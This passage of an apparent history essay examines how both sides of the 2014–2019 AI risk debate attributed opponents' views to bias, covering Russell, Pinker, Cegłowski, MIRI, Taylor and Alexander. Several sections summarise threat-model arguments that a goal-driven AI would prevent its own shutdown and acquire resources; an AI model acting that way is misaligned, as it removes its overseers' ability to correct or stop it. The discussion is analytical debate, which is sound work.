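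In this scheme, "denial" describes what someone claims and implies nothing about their psychology. Russell says that some denials reflect wishful thinking while others are "more substantial". But the word also suggests a person who can't face the truth, and he does not always keep the two senses separate. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from the book, he writes that one would expect great minds to be debating the risk seriously, but that instead "a great deal of effort has gone into various forms of denial."

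Russell begins with arguments that he thinks hardly deserve a reply. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. A third is that no physical quantity can be infinite, including intelligence, so fears of superintelligence are overblown. The book lists these under the title "Instantly Regrettable Remarks", and Russell says they all came from well-known AI researchers. He doesn't name the researchers in the article, so readers can't check whether they meant the remarks seriously or made them in passing. The remarks show that eminent people can talk carelessly about a subject they haven't studied, but are a poor guide to the best case against worrying.

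Russell also takes on better arguments, and he nearly always answers them before saying anything about the people who make them. He reports that the most common response among AI researchers is that we can always switch the machine off. He answers that a superintelligent machine with a goal would foresee this and prevent it, even without any wish to live, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and that this has not protected them from us. Ng had said that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that the world is already spending heavily on the journey without planning what to breathe on arrival. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean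 and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes this reply from his earlier writing. He also answers LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

A sceptic can follow each of Russell's replies and look for flaws in it, so none of them is Bulverism. The reply about switching off, for example, depends on the machine single-mindedly pursuing an objective, which Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, and someone who expects AI systems to work differently can dispute that assumption. But by filing Brooks's objection under "denial" along with the joke about calculators, Russell encourages readers to see a single psychological condition rather than several arguments of very different quality.

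He also asks the sceptics to prove more than they need to, complaining that they have failed to explain why superintelligent AI will "necessarily" remain under human control. Sceptics who think the risk is negligible only have to show that loss of control is very unlikely, and those who think it is too distant to work on don't have to show even that.

In *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020), Alexander praised the book and wrote that Russell treats the sceptics' arguments "with the contempt they deserve". He also wrote that Russell defends a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, that AI may eventually become smarter than people and that maybe we should worry about it. Many sceptics had been responding to stronger claims, such as a machine that improves itself within days, and refuting their objections to the weak claim doesn't answer their doubts about the strong ones. Russell ends the chapter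 on the debate by quoting, with approval, Alexander's 2015 passage about how little the sceptics and believers disagree. If that passage is right, many of the people Russell accuses of denial already supported some early work on the problem.

### The AI100 report and the bus driver

Russell suspected that tribalism was behind one sentence in a 2016 report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* contrasted real AI with AI in films, and said that a "race of superhuman robots" was not in sight and was probably not even possible. Russell took this to mean that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, and said that as far as he knew no serious AI researchers had said so publicly before. He likened it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

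He asks what could have motivated the claim. He notes that the report offers no argument or evidence for it, and wonders what evidence there could be that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He then writes, "I suspect that the main reason is tribalism," by which he means an instinct to close ranks against perceived attacks on AI. Looking for a motive is more reasonable here than in most of the cases he discusses, because the report asserted the claim without supporting it.

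His diagnosis still needs evidence, and he offers only the oddity of the sentence. Some of that oddity comes from how he reads it. The phrase "race of superhuman robots" and the contrast with films suggest that the authors had film robots in mind, and they hedged with "probably". They may have wanted to calm the public, as the 2009 panel had proposed doing, or they may have believed what they wrote. In Etzioni's poll, which AAAI ran earlier that year, a quarter of the respondents said anonymously that superintelligence would never come, when they had no audience to defend the field against.

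Two of the sceptics Russell answers also make tribalism a less convincing explanation. Kelly, a technology writer, and Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, both dismissed the risk, though neither had an AI researcher's career or loyalty to the field. They resemble the men in Kunda's caffeine experiment, who had no reason to resist the article's conclusion. The comparison is imperfect, since Kelly and Pinker know less about AI than the researchers do and may have commitments of their own, such as optimism about technology. But their cases show that people can arrive at these objections without belonging to the field.

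Russell was bluntest in an interview with California Magazine, excerpted in *AI Heading off a Cliff?* (2019). The interviewer described his book's comparison of AI optimists to a bus driver who accelerates towards a cliff and tells the passengers not to worry, because the bus will run out of petrol first. "I think this is just dishonest," Russell said. "I don't even believe that they believe it." He called it a defensive manoeuvre to avoid thinking about where they were heading.

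The comparison identifies a tension, since someone who is paid to build human-level AI owes an explanation if they also say it can't be built. But a researcher who improves software for detecting tumours is driving towards the cliff only if that kind of work leads to superintelligence, which is one of the things sceptics dispute. Russell also conflates two accusations that need different evidence: that the optimists are lying about what they believe, and that they are engaged in motivated reasoning to avoid an uncomfortable thought, in which case they may be sincere. The anonymous answers to Etzioni's poll count against the first accusation more than the second, because people can deceive themselves in private too.

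Russell ends his 2019 article by asking the AI community to stop its "descent into tribal name-calling". He had good reason to ask, since Etzioni had accused Musk and Hawking of being frightened of new technology. But Russell's own talk of tribalism and denial made his audience less likely to accept the request.

### Explanations that apply to everyone

Other advocates in these years attributed complacency to human psychology in general. In a talk at a TED conference in June 2016, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris described what he called a failure of intuition. He said that nobody would find it entertaining to hear that their grandchildren would probably starve, whereas "death by science fiction" is fun. According to TED's transcript, he said that people seemed unable to respond to the danger with appropriate emotion,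 and that he couldn't either.

Since Harris includes himself, this explains why people who accept the argument do so little about it, rather than what is wrong with sceptics. He argues that those who reject it must find fault with one of three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing, that we will keep improving our machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. Together these make superintelligence likely, but they don't show that it would be dangerous. For that Harris relies on the claim that the slightest divergence between a far more competent machine's goals and ours could destroy us, which a sceptic can reject while accepting all three assumptions.

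Harris did complain about AI researchers in particular. He found what they say to reassure people among the most frightening things, and compared Ng's remark about Mars to telling someone not to worry their pretty little head. But he also answered the remark, arguing that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so saying it is 50 years away doesn't show that worrying now is premature.

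In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, Yudkowsky returned to the fear of embarrassment that he had written about in 2008. He described a well-known experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but students sitting with people who stayed calm usually stayed where they were. He attributed this to fear of looking foolish. Everyone hears a fire alarm, so nobody is embarrassed to leave the building, but he argued that no such signal would come for AGI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who wait for one will, in the average case, not act until "it's essentially over".

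In one respect, this explains the field's calm better than tribalism does, because it doesn't require anyone to have judged the evidence badly out of loyalty or self-interest. If each researcher is calm partly because the others look calm, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, for the reason Goldman gives about experts who merely follow one another. Yudkowsky also kept the explanation separate from the technical dispute, and answered the claim that nobody can do useful safety work yet by referring readers to three published research agendas. But the mechanism works equally well in reverse. In a community where everyone is alarmed, a member with doubts may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish or callous.

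### Money and careers

Sinclair's line about salaries does not appear in Russell's 2019 article, Alexander's 2015 post or Harris's talk. Russell suspected that researchers were sceptical out of loyalty to their field. In a profile carried by the NZ Herald, he brought up the fossil fuel industry's profits to illustrate how a system can pursue a fixed objective at everyone else's expense, not to draw a comparison with AI researchers' pay.

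Alexander's post treats researchers' concern about funding as a sensible reason for caution. He quotes a Slate article that cites a 2013 complaint by LeCun that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Slate's writer agreed that researchers were right to fear hype, because disappointed expectations often lead to harsh cuts in research budgets. This gave researchers a financial interest in keeping public expectations low. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper on deliberately malicious AI was published, senior researchers similarly contacted its authors, worried about how it might affect the development and funding of AI research. Both cases show that researchers had a stake in what the public hears about AI, but not that the stake changed what they believed.

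Yampolskiy quoted Sinclair against AI researchers in 2021, but he dates his first use of the phrase "AI risk denier" to a 2015 paper.

In 2026, a machine-learning researcher who had entered the field around this time also offered a career explanation, based on memory. The researcher recalled that the leaders of deep learning had spent years as underdogs and were just beginning to succeed, so asking whether success was dangerous would have spoiled the moment. The researcher also remembers colleagues dismissing Russell as part of the older kind of AI that machine learning had overtaken. If that memory is accurate, some of them rejected his warning because of his specialism, without examining it. Others at conferences listened politely to talk of human extinction and then changed the subject to their own work, and the researcher still doesn't know why.

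## 2014–2019: what sceptics said about the advocates' motives

Sceptics had their own explanations for why people feared AI. Oren Etzioni offered one in December 2014, in the article that a LessWrong reader attributed to motivated cognition. In the extracts posted as UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he first argued that the "popular dystopian vision" confuses intelligence with autonomy, and that expecting an AI to pursue its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He then attributed the confusion to "our fears of becoming irrelevant in the world".

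Lewis recommended this order, showing the error first and then explaining its cause. But Etzioni gave no evidence of the fear, and if there was no error, there is nothing for the fear to explain. The reader who suspected him of motivated cognition also disputed his argument, saying that a program that only solves problems is one loop of code away from being an agent. Another reader in the thread, which SeekingEternity (2014) had opened with a link to the article, thought this claim needed much more rigour. Until somebody supplied it, this reader said, advocates couldn't treat everyone who shared Etzioni's doubts as biased, "not if we hope to persuade them".

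### Luddism

In a passage that Russell quoted in 2019, Etzioni compared the fear of AI to that of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. He wrote that when people don't know what a technology will do to their livelihoods, "our fearful minds fill in the details".

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave an annual Luddite Award. Its nominees in December 2015 included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, states that had banned red-light cameras, and California's governor, who had vetoed radio chips in driving licences. In its report on the nominees, ITIF (2015) described neo-Luddites as people who work to convince the public that innovation causes social problems and doesn't solve them. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said in the announcement that the award exposed "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology".

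The alarmists won with 27 per cent of a public vote. But ITIF (2016), announcing the result on 19 January, quoted Atkinson as saying that neither Elon Musk nor Stephen Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that it was hard to think of anyone who did as much as Musk to advance AI research. Autoblog had already found the label odd for a co-chairman of OpenAI, the new AI research company, in *For some reason Elon Musk was named a Luddite this year* (2015). With the charge of Luddism set aside, the remaining complaint was that doomsday talk would spook policymakers and reduce investment. That might be true even if the danger were real, and the announcement did not argue that the risk was small.

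Russell called Etzioni's passage a "classic ad hominem argument". He replied that Hawking was used to scientific reasoning, that Musk had supervised AI projects, and that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who had also raised concerns, were clearly qualified to discuss AI. This answers a charge of ignorance better than a charge of fear, since well-informed people can be frightened too. His stronger reply concerned nuclear power. In the two decades from 1991, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident. If that decline was largely due to accidents, as Russell believed, a disaster threatens investment in an industry more than warnings do. Yet in the same article Russell attributed the AI100 report's scepticism to tribalism, with no better evidence than Etzioni had for attributing the advocates' concerns to fear.

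### Projection

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker thought that the advocates were attributing their own psychology, or at least men's, to AI. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He found it telling that few "techno-prophets" imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. The writer Michael Shermer repeated the charge in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017).

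Pinker's evidence was the scenarios themselves, in which robots depose their masters. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal must come from elsewhere. In his view, humans want power because natural selection made them that way, and nobody has to build the same desire into a machine. He also expected progress to be slow enough for engineers to add safeguards at every stage, as they do with table saws and food processors.

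The advocates' main argument starts from the same premise as Pinker's, that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Russell replied to Pinker by extending his own point about the off switch. He argued that a machine would also try to acquire resources, because they help with almost any goal, and that it would do so "regardless of its gender". Someone can reject that step, but it doesn't rely on the machine having a male primate's ambitions, so Pinker was explaining the psychology behind an assumption that the better-known advocates weren't making.

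Pinker later addressed the advocates' argument itself in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay published in 2019. He separated the fear of power-hungry robots from the fear of a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal too literally. He called the second scenario self-refuting because it requires engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand what people meant. This objection is technical and doesn't depend on the motives of "tech prophets". An advocate would answer that a machine may understand what people meant and still not be built to act on it.

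### Religion

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in superintelligence to religion. The piece, based on a talk, appeared on 14 November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists discuss each other's ideas. Lanier said technical people who reject traditional religion often recreate its superstitions. In his account, they expect an end of days, after which an entity with supreme power will run the world, and they believe people should live in awe of it.

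Lanier had said much the same about enthusiasts for the singularity. The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* quotes an earlier remark of his about "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture", and notes that the historian David Noble had traced a religion of technology back about a thousand years. On Edge, Lanier treated people who welcome the machines and people who dread them as believers in the same myth. He said that translation software depends on examples from millions of human translators, who go unpaid because the software is presented as a mind that does the work by itself. The profits go to "whoever runs the top computers", he argued, much as offerings to a god once supported its priests. His accusation about money concerns technology companies, not the charities that warned about AI. Lanier said that he had done well out of the digital economy himself,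 and that he respected Musk and Hawking.

Lanier did accuse the technology world of avoidance. He argued that if somebody learned to print cheap assassination drones, it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm directed them, because the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. Controlling actuators requires difficult politics, which he thought people in technology avoided by losing themselves in "fantasies of AI". He offered no evidence for this motive beyond his acquaintance with the industry. The drone argument is reasonable but limited, because Bostrom was worried about a system clever enough to find actuators that people had failed to guard. Lanier replied only that no such algorithm existed "for the time being".

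Others took the comparison seriously. Edge lists Russell and Pinker among those who joined the discussion, and MIRI (2014) wrote about it on its blog within days.

### Cegłowski's inside and outside views

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made the most elaborate case of this kind in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published it on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). Unlike the other sceptics, he explained why he thought it legitimate to judge an argument by the people who believe it.

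Cegłowski opens the talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. He calls this a legitimate concern, which they settled by calculation. He then sets out six premises behind Bostrom's argument: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, minds far better than ours are possible, computers can still get much faster, an electronic mind would work at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself. To illustrate the conclusion, he describes a robot comedian that improves itself over a weekend until humanity dies laughing. He says he is caricaturing the argument to "vaccinate" his audience against it.

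Cegłowski begins his defence of the method with his own gullibility. After listening to late-night radio about UFOs, he would pull over under a streetlight, convinced that one was about to abduct him. He later read Scott Alexander on "epistemic learned helplessness". Alexander had found crank histories convincing, then their rebuttals, and so on. Since the histories contradicted one another, his being convinced by one was weak evidence that it was true. Cegłowski applies this to superintelligence, whose believers are often "freakishly smart" and can out-argue most people whether or not they are right.

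Cegłowski imagines visitors in robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. On the "inside view", a listener questions them about the UFO and is persuaded after an hour. On the "outside view", the listener notices that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult. Cegłowski says he wants to use both views. He gives eleven arguments about AI itself, then eleven about what belief in superintelligence does to people and to the industry.

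The defence works for listeners who would find an argument equally convincing whether it was true or false. For them, its persuasiveness isn't evidence that it's true (the likelihood ratio is 1), so they have to rely on other evidence, including evidence about the speaker. Goldman's novice is in this position. But listeners who can't trust their reaction to a clever argument also shouldn't trust their reaction to Cegłowski's very funny talk against one. Alexander himself took AI risk seriously, so the habit of mind he described doesn't necessarily lead to Cegłowski's conclusion.

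A larger problem is that most of the eleven outside arguments aren't evidence about whether the risk is real. In Cegłowski's analogy, the visitors' robes were supposed to show that they were probably wrong. When he turns to AI, though, he asks, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" and answers that it makes people grandiose, eager to collect everyone's data, and inclined to see themselves as Batman. He accuses Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, of working behind the scenes to swing an election. All of this could be true of people who were right about AI. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) remarks that nobody would set the nuclear security budget based on the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

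Cegłowski's comparison with religion, which he calls "Religion 2.0", bears only weakly on the truth. He points out that the imagined AI is all-knowing and all-powerful, that it offers four routes to immortality, and that believers feel they must act now. He adds, "And of course, they need money!" An organisation trying to prevent a real catastrophe would also say that time was short and ask for donations, so urgency and fundraising hardly distinguish a true warning from a false one. The promise of immortality is better evidence of bias, because people want to live for ever and may accept poor arguments that they can, but it explains hope for superintelligence more easily than fear of it.

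Two of Cegłowski's other arguments are stronger. He says that outlandish ideas earn a person credibility among AI risk enthusiasts. If so, the group would produce alarming claims whether or not they were true, and outsiders should discount them. His main example of a believer with wild ideas is Ray Kurzweil, an optimist who expects never to die. MIRI replied that researchers paid more attention to Bostrom's careful work than to Kurzweil's, but offered this as an impression, without figures. Cegłowski also compares AI risk to string theory, because nobody can test either by experiment and mistakes therefore go uncorrected. MIRI conceded that the difficulty of testing was "a huge problem".

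MIRI, which Cegłowski had likened to a religion, answered each of his twenty-two arguments. He had argued that Hawking couldn't talk his cat into a carrier, and that a bodiless AI might be just as helpless with people. MIRI replied that anyone with an internet connection can hire someone to do the job. Cegłowski also suggested that an AI might be as unambitious as his brilliant room-mate, who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft. MIRI thought this worth aiming for, but said that engineers would have to work out how to build such a system, since "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". It also praised his summary of Bostrom's case, and ended by listing five propositions and saying it would be much more sympathetic to him if any of them turned out to be false.

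MIRI agreed that an idea's crankish appearance counts against it at first, but held that appearance matters little once a listener has heard the arguments. It argued that an insult works equally well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that it is 5, whereas showing that a claim leads to a contradiction works only against the second. It added that if the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him.

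The clown example makes the case look stronger than it is, because anyone can check a sum, while Cegłowski was speaking to people who couldn't check claims about superintelligence. If they rejected everyone who promises to save a billion lives, they would be right nearly every time, though they would have been wrong about Borlaug. MIRI replies that such a mistake is intolerable when the stakes are high and experiments are costly. This comes close to multiplying huge numbers by tiny probabilities, which Cegłowski had complained about. MIRI also used the outside view to support its cause, naming ten respected researchers who made it look good. Two of them, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had reported the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism".

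Cegłowski's opening example also presents a difficulty. In it, physicists dealt with an outlandish fear by taking the inside view and doing the calculation. He says they could do this because they understood nuclear reactions, whereas our understanding of the mind is where chemistry was in the time of the alchemists. Such limited understanding is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but it is no reason to be confident that the danger is small.

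The talk was popular well beyond its first audience. Boing Boing quoted it in *AI alarmism* (2016) and recommended it again in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), whose headline comes from the talk's comparison with religion rather than its technical arguments.

### Careers, donations and pay

In these texts, the sceptics directly accuse the advocates of profiteering less often than they accuse them of fear or faith. Cegłowski mentions money in a single sentence and gives no figures. Neither Cegłowski nor Lanier, nor Pinker in 2015, claimed that Bostrom had raised the alarm to sell books.

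Pinker used a version of the salary argument in January 2019 against Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk. In Salon, Torres had accused Pinker of misusing quotations in his book *Enlightenment Now* and suggested that he might have deliberately concealed errors. In a letter printed in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker replied that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning about AI, so a book that dismissed the threat "poses an existential threat to Phil Torres's career". (Torres then published under that first name.) Pinker offered no evidence about Torres's income, but he also answered the criticisms. He argued, for instance, that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was making paperclips, when even his food processor has a safety guard. Torres complained in the comments that calling the article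 a hit piece was a way to get it dismissed unread.

Reported pay figures suggest that AI specialists in industry had more money at stake than the Singularity Institute's staff. The institute's accounts for 2009 listed Yudkowsky's pay as $95,550, which its staff said a payroll error had inflated. They said in 2013 that the institute had never paid anyone more than $99,000 in a year. The New York Times reported in October 2017 that large technology companies were paying typical AI specialists, including some who had just finished their doctorates, between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and shares. DeepMind's accounts for 2016 showed staff costs of $138 million for about 400 people, or about $345,000 each.

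Safety organisations also had far less to spend, although their funding was growing. Musk gave $10 million for safety research in 2015, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. DeepMind's staff costs for a single year were more than thirty times that grant, so a capable programmer who wanted money had little reason to choose MIRI.

OpenAI doesn't belong clearly to either side, because by 2016 someone could take AI risk seriously and earn as much as anyone in the field. Its founders presented it as a way to make AI safe and beneficial. Autoblog described it as having a billion-dollar endowment, though the money consisted of pledges. According to the New York Times, it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Sutskever was one of the ten researchers on MIRI's list.

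The salary argument depends on whether someone would lose their income by changing their mind, not just on how large the income is. Shane Legg kept working at DeepMind while warning about AI, so an industry salary didn't always depend on denying the risk. An employee of MIRI who decided that the risk was negligible would have had no reason to stay. The advocates' pay, though smaller, was therefore more closely tied to their opinion, but those with the right skills could have earned more by leaving. Industry researchers had more to lose if the public became afraid and governments restricted the work, but a single researcher's opinion would have made little difference to whether that happened.

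People also get much besides pay from a cause or a profession. Deep-learning researchers, for example, took pleasure in finally succeeding, and an advocate may enjoy belonging to a small group that sees what others have missed. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker quoted the writer Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking", which gives historical meaning to the lives of people who believe they are in the last days. Zencey, who thought that an environmental apocalypse was approaching, told Pinker that he had warned of the seduction, but "that doesn't make it wrong". Pinker agreed, and said he had answered Zencey's case in the chapter on the environment.

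## 2019: safety researchers argue over arguments from bias

In July 2019 people who took AI risk seriously began arguing among themselves about when it is fair to bring up someone's motives. It started on 11 July, when Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published the essay *The AI Timelines Scam* on LessWrong. Timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and Taylor argued that the pursuit of funding was making them too short. Her charge covered companies and enthusiasts who welcomed AGI as well as safety advocates. But a short timeline makes safety work look urgent, and her opening example was an organisation that worried about bringing AGI closer.

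Taylor didn't name the organisation. It said that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of its reasons were secret, and that revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought the colleague had immediately given the most likely explanation.

If an organisation keeps its reasons secret, listeners have only its word to go on, so they have good grounds to ask what it stands to gain. They can't infer much from the secrecy itself, because an organisation with a dangerous insight would keep quiet too. One reader imagined a researcher who worries that terrorists will take up biological weapons. If somebody publishes an essay saying that such weapons are too hard to make, she can't refute it without explaining how to make them. Another reader suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters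 publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they are withholding.

### Taylor's evidence

Taylor's evidence about money came mostly from earlier projects. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. Taylor wrote that many people already considered it a failure by 2013. Her other example was Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a ten-year programme that Japan began in 1982. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the US Defense Department began its own large programme. In 1992 the New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately admitted that colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to get government money. Taylor likened this to claims that safety-minded people had to build AGI before DeepMind or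 China did.

The admission reported in 1992 is good evidence about that episode, because the scientists were speaking against their own field. It shows that this kind of exaggeration can happen, but not how common it was in 2019.

Taylor also argued that AI researchers punish their critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which, in her summary, argued that the techniques popular at the time could not produce AGI. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, called it "garbage". Dreyfus taught at MIT, and he recalled that his colleagues in AI didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public. One of Taylor's readers objected that Dreyfus had gone further than she said and had claimed that the whole approach left out forms of thinking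 that humans rely on. That stronger claim may explain some of the anger, but it doesn't explain why his colleagues were afraid to be seen with him.

Her modern example was Gary Marcus, a psychologist who wrote in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inference and lacked ways to represent causes. In 2018 he tweeted an article in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, seemed to agree, and said he had been making much the same point since 2012. Zachary Lipton, a professor of machine learning, replied that saying something louder is not the same as saying it first, and asked for concrete solutions. LeCun said he and Bengio were trying to fix the problem while Marcus only criticised. A DeepMind researcher thought Marcus should submit his criticisms to NeurIPS, a leading conference, instead of writing for the New Yorker. Taylor pointed out that nobody in these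 exchanges had said Marcus was wrong. She argued that if critics must always offer their own route to AGI, people will keep hearing reasons to think AGI is near.

This case turned out to be weak. LeCun wasn't defending short timelines, and had told the public that "we're very far from building truly intelligent machines". Lipton commented that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context, and that he was more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Taylor added a note to the essay. Others said that researchers disliked the tweet because Marcus seemed to be claiming credit for a view they already held. Taylor clarified that she was criticising norms that kept the short timelines in circulation, whatever the individuals believed. Such norms could have that effect, but a few irritable tweets don't show that they did.

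### Why not just discuss the technology?

Taylor expected readers to ask why she hadn't just assessed the technical arguments. She answered that "no one can model the technical arguments in isolation", least of all people without expertise in AI, because they depend on others to decide which papers are accurate and which ones reach them. She added that the date of AGI depends partly on what people choose to build. She said a well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, in case this made AGI arrive sooner.

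Goldman makes a similar point about novices, who have to take most of an expert's premises on trust. This is a good reason to study a field's social side as well as its technical side, but Taylor's essay left the technical side out. She wrote that she had little to add to Marcus, and that she would have written a substantially different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical case for early AGI had merit. Her account of why people believed in short timelines therefore assumed that they were wrong, which is Bulverism unless Marcus had already shown that they were.

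A commenter asked which of Marcus's arguments Taylor meant and looked at a preliminary document of hers. In it, she gave a 99 per cent probability that human-level AI would need over 10,000 times as many lifetimes of training as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had needed games of Go. The commenter put the probability at about 50 per cent and noted that Taylor had acknowledged guessing. Taylor answered that acting strategically in the world over a month is much harder to learn than a single game of Go. Others could examine this disagreement without considering anyone's motives.

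Taylor also said that she was accusing most people of something closer to motivated reasoning than to conscious lying, a deception hidden from the deceiver's own attention. Yet she called the result a scam in her title and concluded that "people are being duped into believing a lie".

### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander objected to using "lie" or "scam" for honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. He expected that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased, like everyone else. Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff had been of lying to his investors, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way. Investigators could confirm that by auditing Madoff's fund, but nobody had carried out an equivalent check on the forecasts. Alexander later wrote a separate essay arguing that "lie" should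 mean a statement the speaker knows to be false.

His main objection was that Taylor had listed biases on only one side. He compared this to calling the Democratic Party a scam because many of its voters came from Democratic families or had seen its advertisements. These influences are real, but similar ones affect Republicans, and a serious analysis would try to estimate which are stronger. He thought she could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards *long* timelines. If so, her essay shouldn't change anyone's mind, because readers could have expected such evidence whichever way the field was biased. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

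Taylor denied that she could have written the opposite essay without lying. She replied that courts don't dismiss a case just because a lawyer could argue for anything, since some cases are stronger than others. That is correct, but courts also hear the defence, and other readers soon made that case. One wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among researchers, who associated short ones with hype and feared losing credibility and funding if the hype collapsed. Another noted that the claim "AGI is far off, but narrow AI will be profound" lets researchers feel important without having to think about the danger. A third argued that universities and think tanks gain even more than businesses from describing a technology as dangerous, because they sell advice.

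There were plausible financial pressures in both directions, but nobody in the thread measured them. The essay still partly persuaded some people. One reader strongly agreed that researchers have an incentive to predict early AGI, but didn't think the way researchers treated critics showed it. The same reader then gave significant probability to short timelines, declined to explain why, and cheerfully admitted that this was what Taylor had complained about.

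### When Alexander allows an argument from bias

Alexander published *Caution On Bias Arguments* on his blog six days after Taylor's essay. The post mentions neither her nor AI. He argues that telling people to ignore a view because bias explains it is usually unproductive, for four reasons.

Alexander argues that everybody has biases pointing in several directions. He describes himself as a well-off straight white man, which would suggest a conservative bias, and as a college-educated atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, which would suggest a liberal one. An accuser can pick whichever bias suits the purpose, or invent a new one. Alexander's example of an invented bias is "hidebound Luddite-ism" among opponents of a moon colony, and he wonders whether this is a cause of their opinion or just another name for it. The same question applies to ITIF's Luddite Award.

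He also argues that people notice the biases that work against their own side and overlook those that favour it. In one study, experimenters showed partisans a video about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that was meant to be neutral, and each side thought it favoured the other.

His third reason is that people with a stake in a question often know more about it. When a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher has more to lose but may know more about teaching. When King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be perverse to discount the Jew's opinion as self-interested. Alexander finds no clear principle for when to trust the affected party more or less, and expects people to choose whatever suits them. But some of his examples are disputes about what to do, where a person's interests are part of the question. One of his readers pointed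 out that whether cigarettes are dangerous is a question of fact, and that the answer doesn't depend on whom it would hurt. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is also a question of fact. Still, AI researchers resemble the teacher because they have more at stake than most people and also know more.

Finally, Alexander thinks that such accusations leave the accused with nothing to do. If someone suggests that he holds an opinion because of his upbringing, he can examine his own thinking, but the opinion will still seem right and he won't be able to tell where it came from.

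He makes exceptions, which amount to five tests of whether a charge of bias is worth making:

1. It tells people something new. They may not know that a drug's manufacturer produced the study showing that the drug works, whereas a straight man already knows that he is one.
2. Someone has measured the bias, for instance by finding that 90 per cent of social scientists are registered Democrats.
3. There is a less biased source to turn to. People who distrust studies by drug companies can read studies by independent laboratories, but people who distrust all economists have nowhere to go.
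4. The conversation is private and the people in it trust each other.
5. The bias is one's own. Alexander thinks that he is probably biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he looks for good communist books.

A reader usefully suggested also naming the information that the bias may have caused someone to miss. This would put Kunda's account of selective memory to practical use. An advocate could ask an AI researcher what they make of a particular result, instead of telling them that their salary has blinded them.

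### The bias blind spot

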